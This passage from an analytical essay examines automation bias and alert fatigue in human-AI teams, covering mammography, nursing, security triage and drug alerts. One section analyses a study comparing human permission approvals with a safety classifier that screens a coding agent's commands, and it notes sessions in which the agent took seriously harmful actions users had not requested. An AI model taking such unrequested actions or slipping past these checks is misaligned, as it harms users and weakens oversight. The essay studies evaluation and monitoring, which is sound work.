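Let *a* be the AI's recall. Let *f* be the share of real cases that the reader catches when the AI has flagged them, and *u* the share that the reader catches when it has not. Out of *N* real cases, the AI flags *aN*, and the reader catches *faN* of those. The AI misses (1 − *a*)*N*, and the reader catches *u*(1 − *a*)*N* of those. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

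team recall = *af* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

If the tool closes unflagged items before anyone reads them, *u* is zero and only the first term remains. Team recall for tool A was therefore its 60% recall multiplied by its analysts' 90% recognition, or 54%.

Suppose 1,000 women with cancer attend screening, and the AI flags 800 of them. Working without the AI, readers would find 680 of those 800 cancers (85%) and 142 of the other 200 (71%), or 822 in total. With the AI, they find 760 of the 800 (95%). If they still found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, team recall would be

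0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.71 = 90.2%.

If they found only 39% of those, it would be

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 83.8%.

An evaluator who tested the AI and the readers separately would measure a recall of 80% for the AI and 82.2% for the readers. If the evaluator then assumed that the team misses a cancer only when both miss it, and that their mistakes are independent, they would expect the team to miss 0.2 × 0.178 = 3.6% of cancers, for a recall of 96.4%.

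| Calculation | Cancers found out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|
| Separate results combined | 964 |
| Allowing for correct flags that readers dismiss | 924 |
| Allowing also for cancers that both readers and AI find hard | 902 |
| Allowing also for readers missing more when the AI is silent | 838 |

The last correction is the largest, and neither separate test could have revealed it, because readers did not see the AI's output in either one.

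### An eye-tracking study of breast screening

The fall from 71% to 39% comes from an experiment in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with help from Lunit, a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas and scores each one out of 100. The journal *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026.

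The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

| Cases | Median reader without AI | Median reader with AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed: share found | 71% | 39% |
| 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI flagged: share correctly cleared | 21% | 39% |

The median reader found 10 of the 14 cancers the AI missed when working without it, but only 5 or 6 with it. Surprisingly, the AI's wrong flags made readers more accurate. They correctly cleared 5 or 6 of the 14 cancer-free mammograms with the AI and 3 without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows an example in which the AI marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on that mammogram without the AI,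 and two did with it. Readers may have taken the low scores as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong.

A general reluctance to call women back in the second round would also produce both results. Every reader saw the AI in that round, so the design cannot fully separate the AI's effect from the effect of order. The eye tracking gives some evidence against a general reluctance, because the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong.

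Readers' eye movements changed little. On the cancers that the AI missed, they paused on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This 6% fall seems too small to explain why the share of cancers missed rose from 29% to 61%, although Pesapane, a breast radiologist, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, treats reduced looking as the cause of the misses. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it, which would be the strong form of automation bias. An average over the whole image could also hide a larger change around the cancer.

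*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers also acknowledged as limits that the study used one vendor's software, included few cases that the AI had correctly cleared, and tested readers with little experience of using AI. Ten readers and 14 missed cancers are also too few to measure the drop precisely.

Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors set thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because human readers can dismiss false alarms. They also advise against showing more marks, since the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict, because lowering a model's threshold normally adds marks. The advice also relies on readers being good at dismissing false alarms, which less experienced readers may not be.

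### Experience and wrong advice

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues made automation bias in mammography widely known. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. Each suggestion gave a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

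| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table compares right advice with wrong advice and doesn't show how radiologists perform without any. The AI was also imaginary, its error rate of 30% was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment cannot show how large the effect is in routine screening. The size of the effect varies between experiments. In a more recent one from Milan, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of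 cases.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a real AI product and once without it. The AI raised at least one false alarm on half the scans.

The false alarms mainly affected beginners. Without the AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the falsely flagged spot was harmless. With the AI, this fell to 7 of 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

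Yet the readers as a group did better with the AI. They found 97% of the aneurysms instead of 88%, and reading time fell by about a quarter, from 179 to 136 seconds per scan. They correctly cleared 79% of patients without an aneurysm, with or without the AI. The beginners improved most, finding all of the aneurysms instead of 69%, though they may also have raised more false alarms.

The 97% figure has an important gap because Kim and colleagues did not test errors of omission. None of the scans they chose contained an aneurysm that the AI had missed, so in the formula *a* was 100% and the second term was zero. Their readers would have been vulnerable to such a miss, since many assumed the vendor had designed the software to miss very little and worried little about what it might overlook.

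By the formula, if the AI's recall were 91%, a figure Kim and colleagues cite for such systems, the readers could miss every unflagged aneurysm and still match their 88% without AI. If it were 67%, the lowest recall Kim and colleagues cite, the readers would have to catch about 70% of the unflagged aneurysms to reach 88%.

### Nurses with good, mediocre and poor AI help

Joint Activity Testing, which researchers at Ohio State University developed from 2020, measures people and an AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reports each kind of case separately. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care patients and scored their concern about each one from 0 to 10. A good reviewer gives high scores to the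 patients heading for an emergency and low scores to the rest.

The participants worked under four conditions:

- without AI
- with a predicted probability of an emergency
- with notes from the AI that highlighted relevant data
- with both the prediction and the notes

The researchers' AI Frontiers article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that people did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other patients without AI. A loss of 100% would mean that they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger loss would mean that they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

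Participants working alone easily handled some of the cases that the AI got badly wrong, so testing the nurses and the AI separately would have suggested that they had complementary strengths and would make a strong team. The highlighted notes made little difference, even when they contradicted the AI's prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

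These results also show why a single average can mislead. If every prediction were either as helpful as the best ones or as misleading as the worst, people would still do better on average with the AI even if a third of its predictions were misleading. A hospital could adopt the tool because of that average, and its nurses could still miss emergencies they would have recognised without it.

Most participants were undergraduates rating past cases, so experienced nurses at a bedside might respond differently. The method is also slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and planning it takes expertise. The researchers are building software and writing a guide to make it easier.

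### What security analysts do

Very few controlled experiments have tested how security analysts respond to wrong AI verdicts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls research on how the presentation of an AI's confidence affects analysts' decisions "scant". One small experiment, in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendations to 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. They judged 65% of alerts correctly when the AI showed only its confidence, and 82% when they could also open a written reason. But Rajhans did not report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, so we can't tell whether written reasons help people catch the AI's mistakes. The less experienced participants sometimes accepted written explanations uncritically.

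The best evidence comes from the phishing trial, in which Bono switched some of the agent's verdicts to simulate mistakes. The table shows how often analysts were right when they judged every email, including those the agent had cleared.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts alone | Analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 83% | 54% |
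| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 52% | 46% |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 65% | 86% |

Only the second and fourth rows show statistically significant differences. Analysts checked the agent's "malicious" verdicts about as critically as they would have judged the same emails alone, but they tended to accept its "harmless" verdicts. This made them better at clearing harmless emails and worse at catching the malicious ones the agent missed. Taib and colleagues' mammogram readers similarly had more misses and fewer false alarms.

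Tiredness, as well as the agent's mistakes, may have contributed to the extra misses, because analysts who saw the verdicts read the cleared emails last. The third group read the emails in the same order without verdicts, so including it could separate the two effects, but Bono's breakdown leaves it out. Each analyst also saw only one wrongly cleared email. Of the 56 analysts who saw the verdicts, 46% missed it, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 59%.

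Some of the deference was also reasonable. Bono told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right. One in five emails in the whole queue was malicious (odds of 1 to 4), compared with one in 20 of those the agent had cleared (odds of 1 to 19). An analyst who weighed the evidence perfectly would therefore need evidence almost five times as strong before calling a cleared email malicious, and would miss more of the agent's mistakes. A lower catch rate does not by itself prove that people are reasoning badly, but the missed attacks reduce team recall whatever the cause.

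Bono concludes that analysts gain little from rereading emails that the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. But the control group, which did not see the agent's verdicts, caught 83% of the same malicious emails. The results support hiding the verdict from analysts who reread the emails at least as strongly as they support Bono's conclusion.

### Whether a biased team still does better

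Defenders of AI assistance can reply that automation bias is worth accepting if people find more real cases with the AI than without it. The formula supports this when the AI's recall is high. In the screening example, the AI helped readers find 10 percentage points more of the cancers it flagged and cost them 32 points on those it missed. The gain outweighs the loss as long as

10*a* > 32(1 − *a*),

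which is true when the AI's recall is above 76%. In the example it was 80%, so the biased team still found 16 more cancers than the readers alone.

In Bono's trial, the gain was 6 percentage points and the loss was 29, so the break-even recall is 83%. The simulated agent had 80% recall, so analysts who read every email alongside its verdicts would have caught about one percentage point fewer of the malicious emails than analysts working alone. With 95% recall, they would have caught about four points more. These estimates are rough because the 6-point gain is uncertain.

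Large trials also favour AI assistance. In the Swedish breast screening trial, for example, readers with AI support found more cancers than readers doing standard double reading. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), a smaller reader study, found a modest benefit. Radiologists who read 150 mammograms with the AI tool Transpara had a 4% higher AUC and spent longer looking at the areas that contained cancer, but there were no differences in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. These overall results show whether the AI helps on balance, but they combine the cases where it was right with those where it was wrong.

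People can also trust each other too much. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when an incorrect first opinion came from the AI rather than from a person. Starting with the AI was still less accurate overall (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. If a tier 2 analyst already relies on a tier 1 colleague's notes, replacing those notes with an AI's verdict may therefore add less bias than a comparison with unaided reading suggests.

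Experiments exaggerate the total harm by including so many AI mistakes. The AI missed 35% of the cancers in Taib and colleagues' test, so a 32-point drop on those cases would lower team recall by about 11 points. With the same drop, an AI that missed 10% of cancers would lower recall by about 3 points, and one that missed 5% would lower it by less than 2, before counting any gains on the cancers it flagged.

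The drop from 71% to 39% does not depend directly on how many mistakes the researchers included. It could be larger in practice, because readers may be less suspicious of an AI that is nearly always right than of one that often makes mistakes, and so defer to it more. It could also be smaller, because a test set chosen for the AI's failures may over-represent the hardest cancers. No study described here measured how the drop changes as the AI becomes more reliable.

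Warning people about the problem may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The training did not remove this effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

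### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of a triage tool should report people's accuracy separately for four kinds of item, as in the table from Bono's trial: real cases the AI flags, real cases it misses, harmless items it flags, and harmless items it clears. It should report each result both with the AI and without it. For detection, the most important comparison is how many of the cases the AI misses are caught by people working with it and by people working without it.

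Measuring the catch rate accurately requires many AI misses, and a good AI makes few. Tool B would miss only five of 100 known attacks, which is far too few. It therefore makes sense to test people on a set that contains many AI mistakes, provided that the evaluator then uses the formula with the AI's recall from normal use. That keeps the estimate of team recall realistic even though the test set contains more AI mistakes than people would normally see.

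The result may not last. Hall quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist, who warns that radiologists used to an AI performing well might not notice a change after a software update. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represent its own patients. The same check would help a security team whose vendor changes the model behind its triage tool.

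### Reading before the AI's output appears

Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's output can both measure automation bias and reduce it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, and Pesapane recommends it to trainee radiologists.

Karraz and Shahin doubt that recording an independent opinion can protect people when an AI fails to flag something. In their example, a radiologist records an opinion only when the AI has flagged something, so the radiologist never records one for a tumour the AI missed. That is a weakness of their example, because the procedure also covers the AI's misses if the radiologist records an opinion on every image before seeing whether the AI flagged it.

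In the screening example, readers working alone found 142 of the 200 cancers that the AI missed. If they recorded those findings first and kept them after seeing the AI's output, they would find 902 of the 1,000 cancers instead of 838. The GEMINI study's workflow has this advantage because the AI reads last.

The main drawback is that people must read every item, and the second look takes more time. Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist, discusses this trade-off in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). In his research, jurors were more likely to side with a patient whose cancer or other condition had been missed if the radiologist had read the image only once, with the AI's feedback already visible. A second reading may therefore reduce a hospital's legal risk.

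A security team that bought a triage tool because it could not read all its alerts cannot have analysts record a judgment on every alert before they see the AI's verdict, but it can have them do so for a random sample. Once the team knows which alerts in the sample were real, it can count how many correct first judgments analysts abandoned after seeing the verdict, and how many mistakes the verdict helped them correct. The first judgments show how analysts perform without the AI only if analysts read the alerts as carefully as they would if no AI were going to check their work.

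## How attention falls as alerts repeat

People tend to respond less to alerts as they accumulate, especially when most are false. This is usually called alert fatigue. Tool B escalates about 200 alerts a day, and only about three of them are attacks. After 60 false alarms in a row, an analyst may start to skim, and may read an alert at four in the afternoon less carefully than one at nine in the morning.

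People use the term "alert fatigue" for three different problems. A team may receive more alerts than it can read, so some get no decision. Analysts may judge alerts less accurately as a shift goes on. People also miss targets because the targets are rare, even when they are rested and have plenty of time, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Hiring another analyst would clear a backlog, and shorter shifts might help a tired analyst, but neither would make attacks more common.

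Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures of alert fatigue:

- the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of alerts on which an analyst makes no decision
- the false-positive rate, which they define as the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious
- the fall in decision quality, *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*), where *Q*(*t*) is the analysts' accuracy *t* hours into a shift

They suggest that fatigue sets in when any of these exceeds a limit that each site chooses for itself.

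The uninvestigated rate is the easiest to use, once the team decides whether alerts the AI closes count as uninvestigated. If they do, tool A's rate is at least 98%. The false-positive rate, as defined here, measures the analysts' mistakes, not the detector's, so an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would score a perfect 0%.

Accuracy has the same weakness when it measures people as when it measures triage tools. Suppose an analyst working through tool B's 6,000 alerts at first recognises 90% of the attacks and dismisses 95% of the false alarms, for an accuracy of 94.9%. If the analyst later gives up and dismisses everything, accuracy rises to 98.4%, and the formula treats this as an improvement. If *Q* were recall instead, it would fall from 90% to zero.

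### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran the founding experiment on the low-prevalence effect in 2005. Earlier research had shown that people often miss rare signals that appear only briefly, but a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes how the researchers had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images similar to X-rays of luggage. Tools appeared in half the images in one condition and in 2% in the other. When tools were rare, the volunteers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

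The drop in false alarms and rise in misses suggest that people had started to demand more evidence before reporting a tool. That can be sensible, since an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a tool when tools are rare, but it is a mistake when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. People may also give up searching sooner. Some laboratory misses are probably slips, in which people press the "nothing there" key out of habit and would correct themselves if they could.

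Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts are also affected in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was a study.

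| Reading conditions | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | Cancer-free mammograms flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal clinical work | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Study session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in misses is statistically significant, unlike the difference in false alarms. In the study session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in normal work, even though the researchers had rated six of those seven as difficult.

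Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists missed fewer cancers in the study session, which lasted about three hours, than in their ordinary work. But the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the study session, the radiologists knew that nobody's treatment depended on their answers, which could have made them freer to report a doubtful spot. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a cleaner test is impractical because radiologists would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal images.

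A kind of target can also be rare even if targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If analysts behave similarly, a team that often sees phishing could still overlook an unusual attack.

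The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had missed. Adding a second reader helped in one experiment but not in another.

Their own remedy was to add known targets. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of searches. Mixing 50 extra searches that all contained a T into 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary searches. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mostly helped people find targets resembling the added ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily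 missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, rarity and inattention are less separate than the three-way division suggests, because having little to find lets the mind drift.

AI triage could reduce the problem by raising the share of real cases in the queue that people read. Tool A raises it from 0.1% to 3%, and tool B to 1.6%. But volunteers in the 2005 experiment missed many targets when the share was 2%, so analysts using either tool may still be in the range where people miss rare targets.

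### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the developer approves commands before they run. In auto mode, a classifier reviews them instead and blocks those it flags as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a switch to auto mode for several subscription plans in August and presented a large experiment to support it.

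An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about their approvals.

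The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, so 137 were blocked by both.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
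| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%. They caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed tended to be harder for people to catch too.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Fatigue may explain this drop among testers, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. Testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so the group with 50 or more could contain a larger share of careless people. A tester who has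 seen 50 harmless prompts also has good reason to think that dangerous ones are rare, which would produce the same drop without fatigue.

The fall also explains very few of the 910 misses, because most testers would have approved the dangerous command even at the start of a session. At the early block rate of 17%, about 179 of the 1,053 testers would have blocked it, only 36 more than the 143 who did.

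Some participants may have approved the command because nothing was at stake. The code wasn't theirs, the environment existed only for the study, and they were being paid to finish a task. Developers working on their own computers might read more carefully, or less carefully because many have answered thousands of these prompts. The experiment shows that people can approve an obviously dangerous command at a very high rate, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would catch one in real work.

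Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It makes the classifier, was defending its decision to switch customers to it, and promotes auto mode as a way to let Claude work for longer without interruption. The outside company recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias, and the difference between 143 and 937 is too large for small choices of method to explain. A more serious problem is that Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the experiment, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

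Data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate across all sessions.

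Anthropic also cites users' 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. If 100 out of 100,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users who approve 97% would reject 3,000, which could include all 100 dangerous commands or none of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests. But people also reject safe plans when they want something else, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Stronger evidence comes from users who have given up reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Those commands run without a human decision, so a person's accuracy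 on the remaining prompts doesn't cover them.

### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have studied repeated alerts for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that the drug interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of the alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%.

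A range that wide makes the override rate almost useless as a measure of attention. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) collected override rates and reviewers' judgments of whether the overrides were appropriate. The reviewers were usually pharmacists, doctors or nurses, who used patients' records and published guidelines. The table shows results from one study in their review, by Nanji and colleagues, which covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

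| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides that were appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. Many allergy alerts concern drugs the patient has already taken without trouble. A hospital trying to reduce its highest override rates would give the two types equal priority, although wrong overrides were 11 times as common for kidney alerts.

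Even wrong overrides may have causes other than fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, point out that doctors who were tired of alerts in general should override all types at similar rates. If they wrongly override one type more often than others, they may have misjudged its importance, or the alert's explanation of the danger may be poor. Showing such alerts less often would not help much and could remove warnings that patients need.

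Of the 22 systematic reviews Ray and colleagues examined, only one gave a method for measuring alert fatigue, which was to count alerts. Ten reported override rates, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less and less to the same alert as they get used to it. The researchers analysed 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

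The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients had more complicated conditions.

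Desensitisation should have shown up as a gradual decline after a new reminder appeared. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders for long enough, and only one showed an early peak and then a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in late in the season had often had the vaccine already, which may explain the fall. In an earlier experiment that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. People therefore seem to become used to alerts in some settings but not in others.

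Both findings are about how often clinicians accepted alerts, and neither shows whether they were right to accept or override them. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time. They may have done so out of careless habit, or because their first reason still applied. The drug alert data is even less informative, because clinicians accepted under 1% of those alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further.

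Alerts with high override rates may still be useful. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient safety research, found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with drug alerts reduce medication errors, even though doctors override most of the alerts.

### What security analysts count as false alarms

The best-known figure on security alerts, that 99% are false, comes from one lead analyst. He told Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), for their paper *99% False Positives*, that 99% of his team's alarms were false positives "but we still have to look at them." The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. Estimates of the share of alerts that were real ranged from one in 100 to one in four.

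The interviews showed that many of these alarms were benign triggers, in which the rule works but the activity is legitimate. One analyst described a rule that correctly detects outdated versions of Java, which many companies run knowingly. The same analyst had a customer that seemed to sell folding tables, and each sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm because the same words are a command that deletes a table from a database. The team couldn't switch the rule off because it also detects real attacks.

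This may explain a disagreement in the research. Kokulu and colleagues earlier found that security staff did not consider false positives a major problem, and Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that people disagree about what the term includes. The distinction matters for repairs, because a benign trigger calls for more information about the company, while a faulty rule needs rewriting. It may matter less for attention, because in both cases the analyst opens an alert and finds nothing to do.

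Alahmadi and colleagues warn that constant false alarms can desensitise analysts. Their example is the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool had found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The staff may have distrusted the tool, but one case cannot show why they ignored the alarm. Their interviews record what people think about their work, so they don't measure how many attacks analysts miss.

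Some analysts also described pressure not to dismiss alerts. Companies that monitor other organisations' networks may be fined or look incompetent if they miss something, so their analysts pass on almost anything suspicious and leave the customer to sort through the extra alarms. Repeated false alarms need not make analysts dismiss more alerts if their employer punishes only misses.

### Why fewer alerts may not mean better attention

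A common response to alert fatigue is to remove alerts and watch the override rate. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could fall that much even if pharmacists responded to every remaining alert exactly as before. If they override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 of those 930, they still override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%.

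*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports figures from a hospital with three levels of alert. Prescribing stopped after 97% of mandatory alerts, 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders, or 33% of all alerts. Switching off the reminders would raise the combined figure to 56% even if nobody became more attentive. It would still save time by removing 52,146 alerts that almost nobody acted on.

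Removing alerts may help people do better on those that remain if they are overloaded, as Ancker and colleagues' results suggest. It will not help with inattention caused by the rarity of real cases unless it also raises their share of the queue. A filter that closed half of tool B's escalated alerts at random would halve the reading, but it would also close half the attacks, and attacks would still make up 1.6% of the queue.

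The same question affects the choice between tools A and B, because tool B's analysts read three times as many alerts. If analysts recognise 90% of the attacks that tool A escalates, they find 54. With tool B, they find more if they recognise at least 57% of the 95 attacks it escalates. If recognition fell to 70%, as the share of cancers found did in Evans and colleagues' study (from 88%), tool B's analysts would still find about 66 attacks. But if it fell in the same proportion as it did among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, it would drop from 90% to about 26%, and tool B's analysts would find only 25. The extra alerts could reverse the choice, but only if recognition fell very steeply.

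### Measuring attention with known cases

Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. This measure is better than an override rate because dismissing a false alarm counts as a correct response. But it needs a good baseline. If a hospital starts measuring after ten years of constant alerts, its doctors may already be ignoring them, and a steady rate of appropriate responses would look like an absence of fatigue.

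The share of overrides that were correct is a useful part of such a measure where many alerts deserve action, as with kidney function. Reviewers can estimate this share by judging a random sample of overrides without seeing the doctor's stated reason. The share works badly as a measure where real cases are rare, because an analyst who dismissed all of tool B's alerts unread would be right 98.4% of the time.

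Security teams therefore also need the catch rate on known real cases, which they can obtain by planting test cases in the queue. Comparing catch rates under different conditions can help to separate the causes of a decline:

- *Position in the shift.* A lower catch rate in the last two hours than in the first two, at the same workload, suggests tiredness.
- *Recent alert load.* A lower catch rate after an hour with 60 alerts than after one with 20 suggests overload.
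- *Recent precision.* A lower catch rate after a long run of false alarms suggests that people have come to expect nothing.

These conditions tend to occur together, so a team has to compare them jointly. Suppose analysts catch 90% of test cases in quiet hours and 75% in busy ones, whatever the time of day. If 80% of morning hours are quiet but only 20% of afternoon hours are, the catch rate is 87% in the morning and 78% in the afternoon. The drop looks like tiredness, but it comes entirely from the busier hours. Comparing busy mornings with busy afternoons would show this, because the catch rate is 75% in both. Planting test cases at random times makes such comparisons possible.

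Recent precision needs a longer record than the others. In tool B's queue, almost half of all runs of 50 alerts contain no attack, so the last 50 alerts are a poor guide to what an analyst has learned to expect. Each detection rule's precision over several months is a better guide, since an analyst may trust most rules but ignore one that has often raised false alarms. Test cases should include alerts from any such rule, as well as kinds of attack that the team rarely sees.

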